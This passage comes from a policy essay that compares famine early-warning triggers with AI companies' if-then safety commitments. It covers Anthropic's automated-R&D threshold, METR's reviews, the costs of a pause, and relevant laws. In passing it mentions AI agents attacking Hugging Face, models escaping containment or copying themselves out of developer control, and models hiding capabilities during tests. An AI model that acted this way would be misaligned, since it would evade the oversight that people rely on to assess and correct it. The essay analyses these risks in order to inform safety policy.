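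METR's researchers agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR calculated an implied factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures. Most of the researchers involved at both organizations still leaned towards "not crossed". Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, read the evidence the other way.

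Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removal, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

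Anthropic used the documents for its public share sale to announce that it had met the threshold. Zinner compared three versions of them. On 26 October the company warned investors that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had happened before. On 10 November it declared the threshold met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold on its own, though it called this judgment uncertain.

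Karnofsky had predicted that Anthropic would find it easier to report bad news once the news no longer obliged it to stop, and the declaration fits his prediction. It could equally reflect the legal risk of misleading investors. Either way, the same finding might have had much worse consequences for Anthropic under the old kind of commitment.

The policy's plans for this threshold include recording all critical AI development work, using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and models, and testing models more thoroughly for hidden aims, none of which requires a pause. Anthropic had also promised to build a way of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reported reaching that goal on 6 October, almost three months early.

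On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the initial training of its next model from November to January. The company wanted to improve security and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human intentions. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety progress by January was unsatisfactory.

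The company had also stopped the general release of new advanced models and planned to wait 14 days before using a new model for AI research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that the company had postponed some launches because its safeguards against misuse weren't strong enough.

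An if-then commitment would require holding models back until safeguards are ready. But Anthropic made this decision at its own discretion, nine months after withdrawing its promise to hold models back, and it can end the delay whenever it chooses. The announcement doesn't seem to have hurt it with investors, since its shares rose 16% that day, though one day's trading is weak evidence of what a longer pause would cost.

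### What the law requires

GovAI names three laws that build on the companies' frameworks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks, including the thresholds they use, and to follow it. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a voluntary code sets out how to do this through a written framework.

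California's law makes it riskier for a company to ignore its own promises, but it doesn't specify what those promises should be. A developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and explains why. Anthropic was therefore free to withdraw its pledge less than two months after the law took effect. The maximum fine is also small for a company that raised $81 billion in its share sale.

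Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that no regulation had come close to requiring either a pause under stated conditions or particular ambitious safeguards. The accord that Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed at the White House in September is voluntary, so it didn't change this.

Amodei now wants a law that would block companies from training or releasing models past certain capability thresholds unless their safety and security had improved to match. He has also proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a new model to develop more powerful ones. A US law would address part of Anthropic's argument for dropping its pledge, since its American competitors would have to stop too. It would not bind Chinese developers, who Amodei says are in most cases no more than 6 to 12 months behind.

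## How far does the famine experience apply to commitments on AI?

The famine experience is a good guide to what a commitment should contain and who should check it, but a weaker guide to where a threshold should lie or how an AI developer can afford to keep its promise. No published work seems to compare the two fields directly. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) comes closest, looking for lessons in nuclear safety, pandemic preparedness and critical infrastructure protection. The comparisons with famine below are therefore inferences from the two records, not claims made by the AI researchers named here.

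### Measuring danger before harm

In 2011 donors waited for death rates to rise, which happens only once people are starving. AI tripwires based on dangerous capabilities avoid this mistake in theory, because a model can have the ability to help someone build a weapon before anyone uses it that way. Such a capability is an early warning sign, like a failed rainy season.

Analysts have watched failed rains cause hunger many times, through their effects on harvests, wages and prices. The path from an AI capability to an attack is less certain, because someone has to want the weapon, obtain the materials and avoid getting caught. In his primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky accepts that strict controls on materials and DNA synthesis could make such weapons infeasible even for people with expert advice. A capability trigger therefore has basis risk. A model could meet the trigger when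 other controls already prevent an attack, or an attacker could use a capability that nobody had tested for.

Thompson and Gibbins (2026) recommend considering humanitarian outcomes when choosing how to evaluate forecasts used in aid. AI developers can't do this for catastrophes that have never happened.

Acting late can also be worse with AI. About half of the deaths in Somalia came after the famine declaration, so late aid could still save many people. But a company that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies, so a trigger is useful only if it comes before the release.

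### Who measures and who decides

FSNAU and FEWS NET depended on donors for their own funding, but neither had to pay for the response when it reported a crisis. An AI developer usually tests its own model, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, and bears the cost if it has.

Aid agencies also grade hunger on one shared scale, while each AI developer writes its own. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) that published thresholds differ substantially between companies and that nobody can reliably confirm that a model has crossed one.

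A shared scale and independent analysts don't guarantee accuracy. IPC analysts seem to place too many areas just below the 20% line, although they have no sales to lose by placing them above it. A developer has a much stronger motive to place its models below a threshold, and Karnofsky has described the pressure at Anthropic to do so. Researchers had thousands of IPC assessments to check for bias. Too few AI models have come near a threshold for anyone to detect a similar pattern, so outsiders would have to examine the evidence for each model.

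Outside review is hard to arrange. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 required it only at a very high level of capability, for reasons Karnofsky gives in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. A reviewer could criticize the company unfairly, and the company would struggle to answer in public without revealing secrets. Anthropic also had trouble finding reviewers without ties to it, because many of its employees belong to the same community as the safety nonprofits and could become major donors to them. METR's later review shows that these problems don't make outside review impossible, though Anthropic still controlled how much of the evidence METR could publish.

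### The weapons commitment as a drought plan

The table sets out Karnofsky's weapons-adviser example in the format of OCHA's 2020 drought plan for Somalia. The last column is a judgement about what the commitment would need before someone could carry it out the way an aid agency carries out its plan.

| Field | Somalia drought plan | Weapons-expertise commitment | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
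| Trigger | Projected share of people in Phase 3 or worse passes 20%, plus one further condition | A model gives a malicious beginner a substantial chance, perhaps over 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon | A test result that counts as meeting it |
| Plan | A list of measures, with the cost and delivery time of each | Determined users reliably fail to get the advice, and terrorists are very unlikely to steal the weights; otherwise no release or storage | Named tasks, and how long each takes |
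| Resources | Money from CERF, which released $15 million in 2020 | None named | A budget for the safeguards and for the cost of waiting |
| Decision-maker | The UN's coordinator checks the trigger, and the head of OCHA sets the sum | The company, which may inform its board | Someone outside the company with power to decide |
| Review | Outside researchers study the activation | Audits that companies say they intend to commission | A date, and a duty to publish the result |

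Companies have filled some of these gaps since Karnofsky wrote the example in 2024. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, which cover part of the plan and the review. The largest remaining gap is in resources, and the company still makes the decision.

Aid agencies have not solved the problem of review either. They have had three decades of early warning, yet Jaime, Tozier de la Poterie and van Aalst still call on them in *The Long Road to Acting Ahead* to make accountability and learning a regular part of their work.

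A completed version of the weapons commitment might have two triggers. Preparation could start when a model matches human experts at diagnosing problems from photos of laboratory work. The second trigger could be that beginners with the model complete a harmless version of the hardest laboratory steps twice as often as beginners without it. An outside body would announce that a model had met the second trigger, and the company would have 14 days to show that its safeguards worked. Karnofsky's primer suggests a suitable test, in which a team of specialists tries to get dangerous advice out of the model and approves the safeguards only if the team fails. Six months later, the company would publish an account of how well the safeguards had held up.

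The delivery times in the Somalia plan show how early the money for each measure has to arrive. The same reasoning gives the length of an AI company's pause:

length of pause = time needed to build the safeguards − warning time

If safeguards take 18 months to put in place and the first trigger comes six months before a model reaches the tripwire, the company has to stop for a year. If the trigger comes 15 months before, the company stops for only three months, which makes the promise much easier to keep. At its higher levels, Anthropic's old policy left too little warning time to put the required security in place.

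Aid agencies also distinguish "build" funding, which pays for setting up a framework, from "fuel" funding, which pays for the action once a trigger is met (Development Initiatives, *Falling short?*). AI companies already provide build funding when they hire security staff and test their models. The equivalent of fuel funding would be money to cover the income a company gives up while it waits, and none of the commitments described here sets any aside.

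The amounts are also very different. According to Chatham House, funds that held $248 million for forecast-based aid in 2024 released $111 million, which reached 17 million people. A delay that cost a developer $1 billion in sales would cost nine times as much as those funds released worldwide that year. Governments or insurers could in principle compensate the company for the lost sales, but not for the lead it had lost to its rivals.

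### What a false alarm costs

Pedersen warns that a drought alert that proves wrong could divert resources from genuine crises. But cash sent in error still helps poor families. An AI company that pauses unnecessarily gains some time for safety work, but it loses income and its customers wait longer for a useful model.

In both fields, those who pay for early action suffer little of the harm it prevents. Taxpayers in donor countries paid for aid to Somalia, and Somalis died when it was late. A company's interests can likewise differ widely from everyone else's. Suppose a pause would cost an AI developer $2 billion and prevent a catastrophe costing the world $500 billion, of which the developer would bear $10 billion in lawsuits and lost business. Under the cost-loss rule described earlier, the developer would benefit from pausing only if the probability of catastrophe exceeded 20%, while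 the world as a whole would benefit at any probability above 0.4%.

| | Cost of pausing | Loss in a catastrophe | Pause if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world | $2bn | $500bn | 0.4% |
| The developer | $2bn | $10bn | 20% |

If the chance of catastrophe were 5%, the pause would be an excellent bargain for the world and a bad one for the developer.

The largest difference from famine is the role of rivals. Other donors may contribute less when one pays early, but they don't take anything from it, whereas if one AI developer pauses, another may release an equally dangerous model. Karnofsky believes that some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. If a pause by one company prevented only a tenth of the expected loss, the world's threshold in the example would rise from 0.4% to 4%. The developer's would rise to 200%, so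 no probability would be high enough for it to pause out of self-interest. Because a developer that keeps its promise alone may achieve very little, while CERF can do some good that way, there is a strong reason to write developers' promises into laws that cover their rivals too.

The main penalty for a company that breaks a voluntary promise is currently damage to its reputation. Karnofsky expects that if Anthropic missed the goals in its new roadmap, the company would be embarrassed, its leaders would be annoyed, and performance reviews would reflect this. Mengesha proposes a stronger system in which developers, cloud providers and governments would file if-then plans with a public authority, including the resources they had committed. They could lose a bond or insurance if they failed to act on their own triggers.

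The bond would have to be large. If ignoring a trigger earned a company $2 billion, and outsiders had an even chance of finding out, only a bond of more than $4 billion would make doing so unprofitable. But a larger penalty would also give the company more reason to deny that its model had met the trigger. It could therefore lead the company to measure less honestly, unless someone independent was already doing the measuring.

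### No past seasons to test against

Designers of a drought trigger can test it against past seasons. No AI catastrophe has occurred, so AI developers can't tell from experience whether a threshold is too high or too low.

This contrast applies more to drought than to famine. Famines are so rare that researchers could not reliably score the famine projections for Somalia either. Past seasons are also becoming a poorer guide as the climate changes. The Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre's *Future fit anticipatory action* advises agencies against relying only on historical data and recommends regular simulation exercises.

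AI companies could also rehearse, and they could test part of their reasoning. Pedersen's famine forecasting system has a public ledger of its forecasts, graded against what happened. A developer could publish a forecast of when its models will pass a certain laboratory test, and later publish the result. After several models, outsiders would know how well the company foresees new capabilities, but not how often those capabilities lead to disaster.

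A second difference is that an AI developer can directly affect the result of a test, by choosing an easier threshold, testing a model less thoroughly or training it on similar tasks. Rainfall is the same whether or not anyone measures it. Reports of hunger are less neutral, since donors in 2011 suspected agencies of exaggerating, but a developer's influence is much more direct. A model that could recognize a test might also hide what it can do, and its low score would then look the same as a real lack of ability.

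Analysts also know the stages of famine well enough to tell roughly how far a crisis has gone. Experts have not agreed on a sequence of stages for AI. Mengesha gives the example of a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but then fails to improve itself. Companies' policies have no clear trigger or response for this, and experts could reasonably disagree about how serious it was.

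Uncertainty of this kind can itself prevent cooperation. Mengesha cites experiments by Barrett and Dannenberg in which groups had to contribute money to avoid a catastrophe. Cooperation collapsed when players didn't know the threshold for catastrophe, even though they understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate. Famine forecasters face less of this uncertainty because they agree on what a famine is.

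A plan for one danger can also fail against another. Pandemic influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for people spreading Covid-19 without symptoms, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Agencies in Somalia had a similar problem in 2020, when their drought plan released money for locusts and floods.

Mengesha and colleagues therefore suggest asking which government capabilities would help in many AI crises. In their trial, mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the decision rules they tried. Both closely resemble no-regrets actions. The result is tentative, because they rated only 13 of 65 capabilities and gave each at most two ratings.

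### Do capability triggers come too late?

Some critics think AI companies should not wait for another trigger, because models have already crossed lines that people would once have considered alarming. The online post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines a promise written in 2020, under which companies would pause if AI did any of three things:

- behaved in ways that looked deceptive or misaligned, or pretended to be aligned
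- broke out of containment in a simple test
- showed some ability to act as an agent.

According to the post, models have since done all three, or nearly. It concludes that companies should act as if they had made the promise, and pause until safety researchers agree on safeguards and the companies have put them in place. In response to doubts that models have met the conditions, it argues that a company should stop when a system looks potentially dangerous, without waiting until it definitely is.

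The famine record supports part of this argument. Donors got used to constant emergency in Somalia, and people can similarly get used to AI incidents. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents went well beyond the imagined condition, which involved a simple test, yet the training pause that followed lasted only weeks.

But nobody made the promise in 2020, and someone choosing conditions today can easily pick ones that models have already met. "Some ability to act as an agent" is also so broad that harmless systems would satisfy it. Somalia's 20% threshold had a similar flaw, because it could be met even in a good year. The proposed pause has no clear end, because safety researchers may not agree on safeguards for years.

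A company could instead get much of the benefit by publishing a list now of results that would alarm it if they appeared by 2028, and promising to explain itself publicly if they appear and it carries on. This would make a gradual change in its standards visible, though it would not force the company to stop.

Transformer, a publication on AI policy, points out that if lawmakers start work only when a model crosses a predefined threshold, and then need 24 months to pass a law, it may come too late. It favours requiring companies to write and follow their own commitments now, without fixing the thresholds in law, because nobody yet knows enough to choose them well. California's SB 53 broadly takes this approach. Aid agencies act on the same principle when they agree on a plan before the rainy season.

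### Is it too early to act?

The opposite objection is that governments and companies should not restrict AI before anyone has shown that it causes catastrophic harm. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make one of the strongest versions of this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that drastic measures meant to control a superintelligent AI will make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. They would rather reduce the uncertainty first and make society more resilient to whatever happens.

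*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute, adds that attempts to stop dangerous AI from spreading are brittle because they depend on a single chokepoint. A company's refusal to release a dangerous model has this weakness, since it works only until someone else builds or steals a similar one.

Others object mainly to the lack of evidence. The legal scholar John McGinnis wants to postpone regulation aimed at existential risk until regulators know more. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* quotes the investor Martin Casado, who would change the existing rules only once people understand how much more risk AI poses than other computer systems.

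*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that waiting can make the evidence harder to get, because some of the rules that sceptics would postpone require companies to disclose more. Shirin Merola of WFP describes a similar problem for aid agencies in Devex's *Early humanitarian action can save lives, money. But it comes with uncertainty*: "you need money to generate the evidence, but you need evidence to generate money."

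Another reply concerns the size of the possible harm. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which discusses McGinnis's argument, notes that even Cass Sunstein, a critic of precautionary regulation, accepts a large margin of safety when a risk may be catastrophic and nobody can estimate its probability. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) draws on earlier cases to argue that early opportunities for policymaking are important, and that governments can use modelling and historical experience as evidence, in addition to observed harm.

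The 2011 famine shows the harm that can result from insisting on deaths as proof, but it does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor. Nobody in 2011 doubted that drought could kill Somalis, and donors already had surveys showing high malnutrition. The evidence about AI is much thinner. Anthropic, for example, strengthened its safeguards against weapons advice without compelling evidence that the risk was high. We can't yet tell from the record whether this was a false alarm, as a sceptic could argue, or a sensible precaution, as the company could.

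Acting on AI risk doesn't require settling how likely a catastrophe is, because different steps need different amounts of evidence, as the livestock programme and the early food purchases in Wajir did. Testing models, disclosing the results and improving security are worth doing even if the probability of catastrophe is fairly low. A long pause needs much stronger evidence, especially if rivals would carry on.

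Resilience belongs among the early steps. If companies that make DNA to order screened their customers, for example, a biological weapon would be harder to build even if some AI companies showed no restraint. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience, and warn that if they keep putting it off, they may have to resort to harsher and less effective measures later.
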